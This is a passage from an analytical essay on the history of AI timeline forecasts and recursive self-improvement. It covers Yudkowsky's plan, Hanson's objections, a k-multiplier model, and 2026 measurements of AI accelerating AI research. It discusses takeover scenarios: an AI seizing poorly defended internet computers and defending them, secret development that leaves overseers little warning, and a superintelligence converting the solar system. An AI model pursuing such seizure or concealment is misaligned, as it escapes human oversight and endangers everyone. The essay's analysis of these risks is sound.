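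*The Plan to Singularity* was an attempt at such an account. Yudkowsky took as his model Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, the AI researcher who later started CYC. Eurisko applied rules of thumb to problems from game-playing to chip design, and it could also work on the rules themselves. Yudkowsky wanted to match it with free, open-source software, get companies to adopt the result, and build up from there:

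1. Programmers write Flare, a new programming language designed so that other programs can easily read, annotate and change Flare code.
2. Another team builds Aicore, a general framework for AI, and volunteers add modules for particular subjects such as chess or stock prices.
3. The two projects merge, which gives the programming language some common sense. It helps programmers find bugs and makes software cheaper, so an AI industry grows up around it.
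4. Copies of the AI around the world exchange useful tricks through a "Planetary AI Pool".
5. The AI learns to translate any program into fast machine code, including its own. Yudkowsky called this the self-optimising compiler.
6. The AI learns to connect its own modules and to improve parts of its own design.
7. Researchers turn the result into Elisson, the seed AI proper. They explain its whole design to it, from the code up to the reasons for each choice, and give it the goal of thinking better.
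8. Elisson runs on the best supercomputer that money can rent and improves itself past human intelligence.

Much of this is self-improvement of a kind that soon stops. A compiler that optimises its own code runs faster, but it doesn't learn any new ways to optimise, so running it on itself again changes nothing. Yudkowsky expected a similar limit. He thought that even after the sixth step, the AI might be superbly optimised and still unable to do scientific research. He also worried that the AI Pool would make all its easy improvements in the first two days. Elisson also had to be creative, and for this Yudkowsky relied on a separate design document and a promise to "add the spark of creativity".

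He expected Elisson to pass through human level quickly once it came near. Evolution produced human intelligence without brains redesigning themselves, so he saw no reason for a self-modifying program to level off at the same point. He also cited the "historical fact" that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, and inferred that a small difference in general intelligence can make a large difference in programming ability. The comparison is a guess, because Neanderthals had no computers. He thought the AI was unlikely to stop at roughly human level, but if it did, he proposed to go public and hope for the best.

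Outsiders would also have had little warning because he planned for the team to rent the supercomputer quietly and keep its success secret until the AI could reveal itself safely.

Yudkowsky originally wanted an entire industry to build AI because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He changed his view within months. According to a note at the top of the plan, much of it became obsolete after the Singularity Institute was created in July 2000, and a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. If he had kept the original plan, he would have had less to argue about with Hanson, who also thought AI needed a very large number of contributors.

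### A target of 2010 and a forecast of 2020

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". In the plan itself, he distinguished this target from his forecast. He set the target because of the race against nanotechnology, but he expected AI in 2020 if research continued at its current pace and nobody made a special effort.

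The plan's timetable does little to support the target. Yudkowsky called all his development times wild guesses. He hoped to have a usable version of Flare in one to two years and a substantial number of Aicore users after about four, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years before the deadline for everything else. He thought six should be enough, but he saw no point in working out schedules beyond the first stages.

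By October 2000 the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its AI would become smarter than people sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky had been aiming for 2010 in January, and it was now one of the two years his institute thought most likely. Unlike the 2020 forecast, the 2010 forecast assumed that the institute would get its funding, so the institute expected its own small team to bring AI forward by about ten years.

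Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had arrived at the range by moving both ends outward until he thought the singularity was unlikely to fall outside it. On another occasion he denied that he was projecting a date at all. He wrote that he had a target, and a reasonable chance of hitting 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year.

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of a futurist mailing list, recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In a reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) kept 2020 as the outer limit and called 2025 ridiculously late. He said the date had changed mainly because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously expected the work to take all of humanity's accumulated programming expertise.

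He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. Neurons run at only about 200 cycles per second, and he thought the brain needs so many of them mainly to make up for their slowness. A fast chip could do the same work one operation after another. His third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster. Finally, he had stopped joking about whether he would ever collect Social Security and started asking how soon he would have to do the things he wanted to do before the singularity.

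That last change replaces a forecast with a safety margin. Somebody who wants to be sure of finishing in time should plan for an early date even if a later one is more likely, but planning for it doesn't change the odds. His confidence in his design was misplaced, as the institute never built the AI. The argument about slow neurons was at least about the right subject, but it has not held up well. Applying the discount to Bostrom's range for the brain gives between 10^10 and 10^14 ops, and Blue Gene/L had passed the top of that range by October 2005 without any breakthrough. Today's AI runs on chips that perform enormous numbers of operations in parallel, the kind of computing he had hoped to do without.

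The institute's forecast range ended in 2020. Long before then, Yudkowsky had told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. It would therefore be unfair to hold the forecast against his later writing. But he still thought AI could improve itself suddenly, and by 2008 he was defending that idea without predicting a date.

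### When gains multiply and when they fade

The disagreement over sudden self-improvement comes down largely to one number. Suppose a program makes an improvement to itself worth 1 unit, and each improvement lets it find another that is k times as large. The gains are then 1, k, k², k³ and so on, and the total after n rounds is:

(1 − k^n) / (1 − k)

If k is below 1, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds 1/(1 − k). If k is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount. If k is above 1, the gains keep growing until something outside the model stops them. Physicists describe nuclear chain reactions in the same way. The reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, and it dies out if the average is below one.

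| k | Total gain after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

After three rounds, it is hard to tell a program with a k of 0.9 from one with a k of 1.1. After fifty, the first has almost stopped improving and the second has gained over a hundred times as much. This is the best reason to think observers might get little warning, because a modest change in design could raise k from below 1 to above it.

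A k above 1 doesn't by itself make the change sudden, because a round of improvement might take an hour or a year. With a k of 1.1 and one round per year, people would have decades to react. k can also change. It should rise as a program takes over more of its designers' work, and fall as the program uses up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky expected the first effect to be stronger as the program approached human level, while Hanson saw no good reason to expect that.

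They also disagreed about where the loop runs. Hanson accepted that the economy as a whole improves itself, and his own growth modes suggested that world output might one day double every week or two. But he doubted that one project working apart from everyone else could keep k above 1 for long. This matters for the danger claim because no single program's goals decide the outcome if thousands of firms across the economy take part in the loop, whereas if it runs inside one project, everything may depend on whether a few programmers specified the goals correctly.

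### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson criticised Vinge's version of the runaway in 1998, arguing that designers tend to make the easy improvements first. A smarter machine is better at finding improvements, but the remaining ones are harder, so its extra intelligence may only offset the added difficulty. In terms of the model, Good's argument gives a reason to think k is above zero, but it doesn't show that k is above 1.

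Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means a very rapid burst of self-improvement by an AI. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Toolmakers use tools, so tools often help improve one another, but he thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

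Hanson thought that one real team had come close to trying this. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use them.

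Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they need supplies from one another. He wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and took it as a good sign for the future.

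### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it. The addition that mattered most to him was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of the machinery that produces the next output. Engelbart's project had little recursivity because the mouse made his engineers' work easier but didn't improve the brains that did the inventing. A seed AI would improve its own intelligence, which it would then use to invent further improvements.

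He also asked how Engelbart differed from the two things he counted as having already taken over the world, the first living things and the human brain. He didn't count farming or industry. Humans didn't share their advantage with chimpanzees, and chimpanzees couldn't have copied it by watching.

Yudkowsky thought AI projects might share less than Hanson expected. Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but teams that want their AIs to pursue different goals have a reason to keep their discoveries secret. The more the programs differ in design, the larger the gaps between them are likely to be. An AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. Hanson answered that he still couldn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

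Engelbart's example is good evidence against the view that clever toolmaking is enough for runaway improvement. It is weaker evidence about a machine that does the inventing, because nobody had such a machine in 1968 or in 2008. The human brain is better evidence that superior intelligence can bring overwhelming power. But no early human redesigned their own brain, and people needed many thousands of years of shared culture to get from stone tools to computers. In 2008 nobody could settle the matter by measuring k for an AI.

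### AI doing AI research

Researchers have since begun to measure parts of the loop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. Each model was given eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and training language models, with 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The models described their experiments to a second AI, which wrote and ran the code. This second AI was the same for every model, so the models' own programming skill made little difference. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

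The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same result. In 2023, GPT-4 was about 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

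The scores that the models reached by the end of the 40 hours have so far doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, even though the models have become much faster at reaching good results. That speedup looks like the beginning of an explosion, but it is compatible with steady growth in final scores if most of the gains come early in an attempt. When an expert's last twenty hours add very little, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time.

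Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 92% tuned or combined existing methods, and the other 8% modified one. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements. It also weakens a common objection to Yudkowsky, that AI must become brilliantly creative before it can speed up its own development, because small improvements may be enough, at least for a while.

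The test problems are easier than real research in one important way, since each comes with a reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. The test also doesn't measure how well a model chooses which problem to work on. Anthropic has built a test that comes closer to measuring this, in which a model has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Such judgements are hard to score, since Anthropic estimates that even human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

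To find out whether all this speeds up a real AI company, as the loop requires, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

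Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, AI's help alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Employees thought the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave this very little weight because they answered casually and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

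AI could double the pace of research even if k were below 1. If it doubled the pace once and then did nothing more, progress would continue at twice the old rate. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues have worked out a modern version of the condition, which Jaffe and Sherburn apply to their own results. They measure a model's ability in points on an index of many benchmarks. For algorithmic progress to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise effective research effort by about 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 0.09, which is about 60% of what is necessary and corresponds loosely to a k of 0.6.

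Their estimate left out the effect of better experiments. In TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, a rate of 0.151 per point (ln 2/4.6), which is nearly enough to reach the threshold alone. But this gain applies only to the part of the research budget spent on AI-directed experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return on better researchers. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

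The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that small problems on one chip resemble the work of a large company. Still, it supports something close to Yudkowsky's picture, in which the gains stay modest while people do an important part of the work, then grow rapidly once people stop. In the autumn of 2026, people were still doing an important part of it. METR found that Anthropic's staff used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

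### Trained networks and the question of warning

Yudkowsky was badly wrong about what kind of program would suddenly improve itself. In the plan, he denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The Singularity Institute also rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear if people added enough data or computing power. Companies built today's models in roughly that way, without designing their skills module by module.

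A language model can't improve itself much by rewriting its source code, because most of its ability lies in billions of numbers adjusted during training. It can help a company write better training programs, prepare better data and choose better experiments, and the company then trains a successor. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A round of improvement therefore takes weeks or months and needs a very expensive data centre, so a program on a small cluster could not easily go through fifty rounds over a weekend.

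He correctly predicted that AI would first become useful in programming. He called source code "the natural domain of AI" and expected cheaper programming to fund an industry that would improve the AI. He also expected that people would eventually program computers by describing what they wanted in ordinary language.

Hanson was right that a large community would build AI through a huge number of small advances, and that several firms would advance together. OpenAI and Anthropic both have frontier models. But he did no better than Yudkowsky at predicting the method, and one of his posts in the debate is titled *I Heart Cyc*. His list of conditions also gives some reason for concern now. Information leaks keep competitors close together, but Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence from the published assessment because it could help other developers go faster. If companies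 get better at keeping such secrets, a leader could get further ahead than Hanson expected.

The secrecy also affects how much warning everyone else gets. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the current name for Yudkowsky's loop.) The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The unreleased models made it much harder to argue that there had been one jump and otherwise steady progress, as somebody could still argue from the public models alone.

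Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later. That delay may be tolerable if the pace of progress takes a year to double, but it would be far too long if doubling took weeks.

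## The argument from AI's past failures and slow software

Yudkowsky's loop needs a first program good enough to start it, and in 2000 it looked as if people would have to write that program themselves. They had been trying since the 1950s, and several leaders of the field had wrongly expected success within a decade or two. Ordinary software still kept crashing, even on machines far faster than any those leaders had used. This record was the strongest argument against superintelligence arriving soon. The argument assumed only that programming would progress over the next thirty years much as it had over the previous forty, so it didn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

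### Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s

In 1955 four researchers proposed bringing ten people to Dartmouth College for a two-month study the following summer. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one such problem that summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that this expectation was plausible at the time. The organisers, who included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were used to turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. They mistakenly thought that because they could formalise part of a concept, they could formalise the rest. They also assumed, without saying so, that most of the brain's processing was wasted, since the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had only 73,728 bits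 of memory.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined the original wording of the best-known early forecasts. He was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had earlier run the Singularity Institute. He puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 |
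| 1959 | I. J. Good | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | An intelligence explosion | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of AI substantially solved within a generation | 1990s |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

The chess champion Simon predicted arrived thirty years late. Good estimated in 1959 that his machine was 20 years away, in 1962 that it was 16 years away and in 1970 that it was 24, so after eleven years of research he expected a longer wait than he had in 1959.

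Some of the most quoted forecasts are less foolish than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, was nearly ready to explore the moon.

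Funding for AI fell after optimism about it faded. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that none soon would, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Three years later Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks, and funding for neural networks then almost disappeared. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to survey the field. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the council wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Lighthill concluded in 1973 that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

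Companies began funding AI again in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Then it shrank, because the rules were expensive to maintain and the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Researchers had predicted this and coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of those years was mostly about commercial products, so the crash is better evidence about hand-written rules than about forecasts of human-level AI.

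This record was good evidence that confident experts could be wrong by decades. It was weaker evidence against the forecasts made around 2000, because those used a different method. Muehlhauser's sources contain only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power, as Bostrom's and Kurzweil's later did. None of these forecasts had yet failed. A wrong forecast for 1978 shows only that human-level AI did not arrive by 1978. The rule that such forecasts always fail will hold every year until human-level AI arrives, so relying on it gives no warning of the arrival.

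### Lanier's manifesto

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". Most are philosophical, such as the belief that people are no more than patterns of information. Two concern timing. They hold that faster chips make software better as well as quicker, and that computers will therefore overwhelm people, perhaps in about 2020. Harvey Blume complained in The American Prospect that respondents argued about practical matters and ignored Lanier's philosophical point, but the question of dates depends on those practical matters.

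Lanier accepted Moore's law and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But people would first have to write a program that could start designing its own successors, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He half-seriously proposed a reverse Moore's law, under which software gets slower and more bloated until it uses up every gain in hardware.

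Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Around 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop that was much faster in every respect, it ran overnight. Part of the explanation is that the work in some jobs grows faster than the data. If the amount of data and the speed of the processor both double every year, a job whose work is proportional to the data takes the same time each year. But a job that compares every item with every other has four times as much work each year on a machine that is only twice as fast, so its running time doubles annually and is about a thousand times as long after ten years. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the capacity of Lanier's disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection that read it.

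Lanier also pointed to what he called software's brittleness. A person can read a sentence with a word missing, but one wrong character can stop a program, because "software breaks before it bends". The problem is worse in large programs, since each new piece has to fit the quirks of all the old ones, and programmers in a hurry add more quirks. Lanier told the Bohemian that he spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software that wasn't brittle.

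Lanier also answered people who hoped that a quickly changing part of a computer would make up for the limits of the rest. In every case he knew of, whatever could change fast could not change very much. Germs, for example, evolve resistance to a new drug within years, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. His example of misplaced hope was a neural network running on Linux that grows until it has a moment of insight and rewrites its own operating system.

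Lanier therefore expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone works to keep computers running. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from superintelligent robots. More seriously, he called the maddening features of computers our species' best insurance for long-term survival.

The laptop example shows that programmers waste hardware, but not that every program must. Chess programs had been turning extra speed into better play for decades. Lanier also qualified his claim, doubting only that Moore's law could outrun these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody had foreseen. This makes the manifesto an argument that the wait will be long, and how long depends on when somebody makes those achievements.

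### The postscript and Kurzweil's reply

Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta that autumn. Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) responded to the exponential charts Kurzweil had shown there. Kurzweil's *One Half of an Argument* (2001) answered both pieces the following July.

Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curves. He said a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the then-recent failures on Mars, and predict the end of space exploration. Kurzweil replied that his charts of computers became clearer as he added more machines. He asked whether Lanier imagined that some calculating device from 1901 was better value than a computer from 2001. That is a good answer for computers, but it doesn't answer the objection to his charts of historical milestones.

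Lanier wrote that dinosaurs had also grown in an arms race, and that a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that a bigger animal isn't always fitter, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage. His answer explains why people will keep wanting faster computers, but not why it should remain physically possible to build them.

Lanier's best example was a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would free every American from working for a living, with a comfortable income arriving in the mail. Kurzweil dismissed this as one magazine's mistake. But Lanier's point was that technology and productivity had grown exponentially, as expected, and people still had to work because of population growth, unequal wealth, habit and law. Someone could likewise predict faster chips correctly and still be wrong that they will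 lead to AI.

Kurzweil used speech recognition to show that software was improving. In 1985, a $5,000 program knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. He estimated from forty years of experience that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing that a dollar buys doubled every year. His figures refute the claim that software doesn't improve, but in giving them he conceded Lanier's main point. At those rates, programmers would be about thirty times as productive by 2030, while hardware would be about 500 million times better value.

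Kurzweil denied that large programs must be fragile, citing the software that lands aircraft. He also invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. Landing software shows that careful engineers can make a complex program reliable. But it has one well-defined job, and engineers test it at great expense, so it is weak evidence of how reliable a program meant to do everything would be.

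Kurzweil was more convincing about how large problems overwhelm computers. He argued that workable methods must exist because the brain handles such problems in real time, even though he estimated that its connections were ten million times slower than electronic circuits. He planned to find those methods by studying the brain. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen of its hearing regions in software, and Kurzweil expected detailed models of all of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism". In 1985, he wrote, biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome could not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it was, because the biochemists already had a method that worked and only needed to speed it up.

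Kurzweil estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while the wiring of an adult brain contains about a million times more. Most of that wiring must therefore come from growth and experience. He argued that programmers could likewise write a fairly small program that organises itself, using methods such as neural networks, and get complex behaviour without the brittleness of explicit rules. This was his most important argument, and he was right, although he also insisted that the brain "is not one big neural net" and expected engineers to need separate models of its regions.

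He also pointed out that he had already allowed time for software to catch up. He expected the software in about 2030, a decade after $1,000 would buy the necessary hardware.

### Dreyfus and Searle

Some philosophers doubted that computers could ever think, but only some of their arguments have anything to do with dates.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus argued that people recognise objects, follow ambiguous sentences and notice what matters in a situation through largely unconscious processes. Someone who recognises a friend's face can't write down how, so a programmer can't turn the skill into rules. Dreyfus also noticed that AI research tended to move from early success to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too.

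Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient, especially from an outsider. Before reading the report, Muehlhauser suspected that its critics were right, but afterward he thought Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The argument bears on timing because, if rules can't capture these skills, decades spent writing rules bring human-level AI hardly any closer.

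But Dreyfus went further, writing that the limit of what computers could do might be near and that in the long run people should think about machines that weren't digital. Muehlhauser points out that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the time. He was right about those methods, but his claim is wrong if taken literally, because today's AI runs on digital computers, and a program can learn from examples a skill that nobody can put into rules.

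Shannon came closer to predicting what happened. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine in which no component has an easily described job. He feared that such a machine would be very difficult for people to invent. Trained neural networks are roughly like this, and people managed to build them because training determines what each part does, so nobody had to work it out beforehand.

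John Searle argued in 1980 that even a computer that behaved exactly like a person would lack true understanding. He imagined himself in a closed room, following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and receive sensible answers, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He concluded that a computer running the same instructions wouldn't understand Chinese either. He put no limit on what the computer could do, so his argument doesn't rule out imminent superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness, and the machine in his example could turn the solar system into a calculator without understanding anything.

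Armstrong and colleagues drew a prediction from the intuition behind the Chinese room. If understanding is hard to fake, a team that builds AI from brain-like parts should beat a team that writes ordinary programs. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this prediction. By 2026 AI on conventional chips was far ahead of anything built from living cells. Lanier's refusal to include computers in his "circle of empathy" is about which beings deserve moral concern, so it isn't evidence about when a powerful machine will exist.

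### Computers as powerful as insects

Bostrom and Moravec accepted that AI had failed and blamed its hardware, which stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful in those years, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec wrote that they went from machines costing millions of dollars in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the mid-1980s. Bostrom wrote that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of an insect and reached about the intelligence of one. He argued that this cause of failure would be gone once hardware was as powerful as the brain.

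Many clever people failed to notice how weak early computers were. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, explained that the machines looked enormously powerful because they did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. But people are bad at arithmetic, and use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit per second. A brain rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform those computers a millionfold. Researchers who worked on vision discovered the weakness sooner. In 1980 a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to travel 30 metres.

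Some AI researchers still thought existing hardware was sufficient and only the right concepts were missing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) said this might be plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous" for sensing, because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

The best evidence for his view came from programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, on machines of about 10 MIPS, programmers wrote detectors for the parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition developed similarly. Sphinx II, a speech recognition program, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings made by thousands of volunteers. In both cases, faster chips allowed researchers to stop writing the difficult part of the software, though Lanier had treated chip speed and software quality as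 separate matters.

Hardware limits explain the stall very well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would take a computer running at 1 MIPS almost ten billion years, so no laboratory could have trained it in 1975, even with the right ideas.

Fast hardware does not guarantee progress in AI. By 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but no breakthrough followed. The breakthrough that came in 2012 needed less computing power than that. A team at the University of Toronto used two graphics chips made for video games to train a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier programs. Together the chips ran at about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2000. A well-funded laboratory could have trained the same network a decade earlier if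 it had known how and had the 1.2 million labelled photographs, which came from the web. Today's language models also needed the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Moravec had written that his route to intelligent machines required "no great theories or insights". The necessary ideas turned out to be fewer and simpler than most sceptics supposed, but people still had to find them, and no one could predict from computing power when they would.

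### Training instead of programming

Ordinary software is still brittle. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Lanier had complained that software requires perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics". AI companies largely avoided this brittleness by training networks, which are enormous statistical models, on data instead of programming each skill. As a result, a language model can usually answer a question full of spelling mistakes.

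The Linux example is now the most outdated. AI companies run huge neural networks on computers that mostly use Linux, and the networks now write software. In 2026 the best model in TasteVal beat the human experts at designing experiments, and METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. People still run the process, and no network has had a sudden insight and rewritten all the software it runs on. But Lanier's claim that people had shown no sign of being able to start such a process is out of date, and so is Dreyfus's suggestion that a limit might be near.

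Lanier was right that large problems require disproportionately more computation. A standard transformer compares every word in a text with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Companies have mostly paid for the extra computation. Lanier expected such demands to cancel out the gains from faster chips, but for AI they haven't.

Moravec was right about learning but wrong about the order of events. He expected robots to advance first, with machines able to do almost any simple chore perhaps by 2010, while programs built for reasoning would still lack common sense. Instead, language models learned a great deal of common sense from text when most household robots were still vacuum cleaners.

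The sceptics' complaint about reliability still holds. Language models make false statements as fluently as true ones, and these errors can be harder to deal with than a crash, because a crash is obvious. The models also do worse without a clear target, as happened in TasteVal when the researchers withheld the scoring method. Lanier noticed in 2000 that people adapt to bad software and then credit it with intelligence, as when they borrow money they don't need in order to please a credit-rating program. People who stop checking a language model's answers make a similar mistake.

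Unreliability limits how much work people can safely hand over to AI, so it can delay some of AI's effects. But it offers little protection against the danger Bostrom described, because his solar-system calculator is itself an example of bad software.

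## Whether nanotechnology or engineered disease was the nearer danger

Even someone who rejected every sceptical argument about software could think AI was the wrong thing to worry about in 2000. If terrorists might soon make a doomsday virus, or tiny self-copying machines that would eat every living thing, then concern about a superintelligence due in 2030 could wait. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later remarked that other risks might be closer than AI.

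Yudkowsky and Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They expected a superintelligence to protect people from the other dangers, so the nearer those dangers were, the sooner they wanted it built.

### Joy's warning about three technologies

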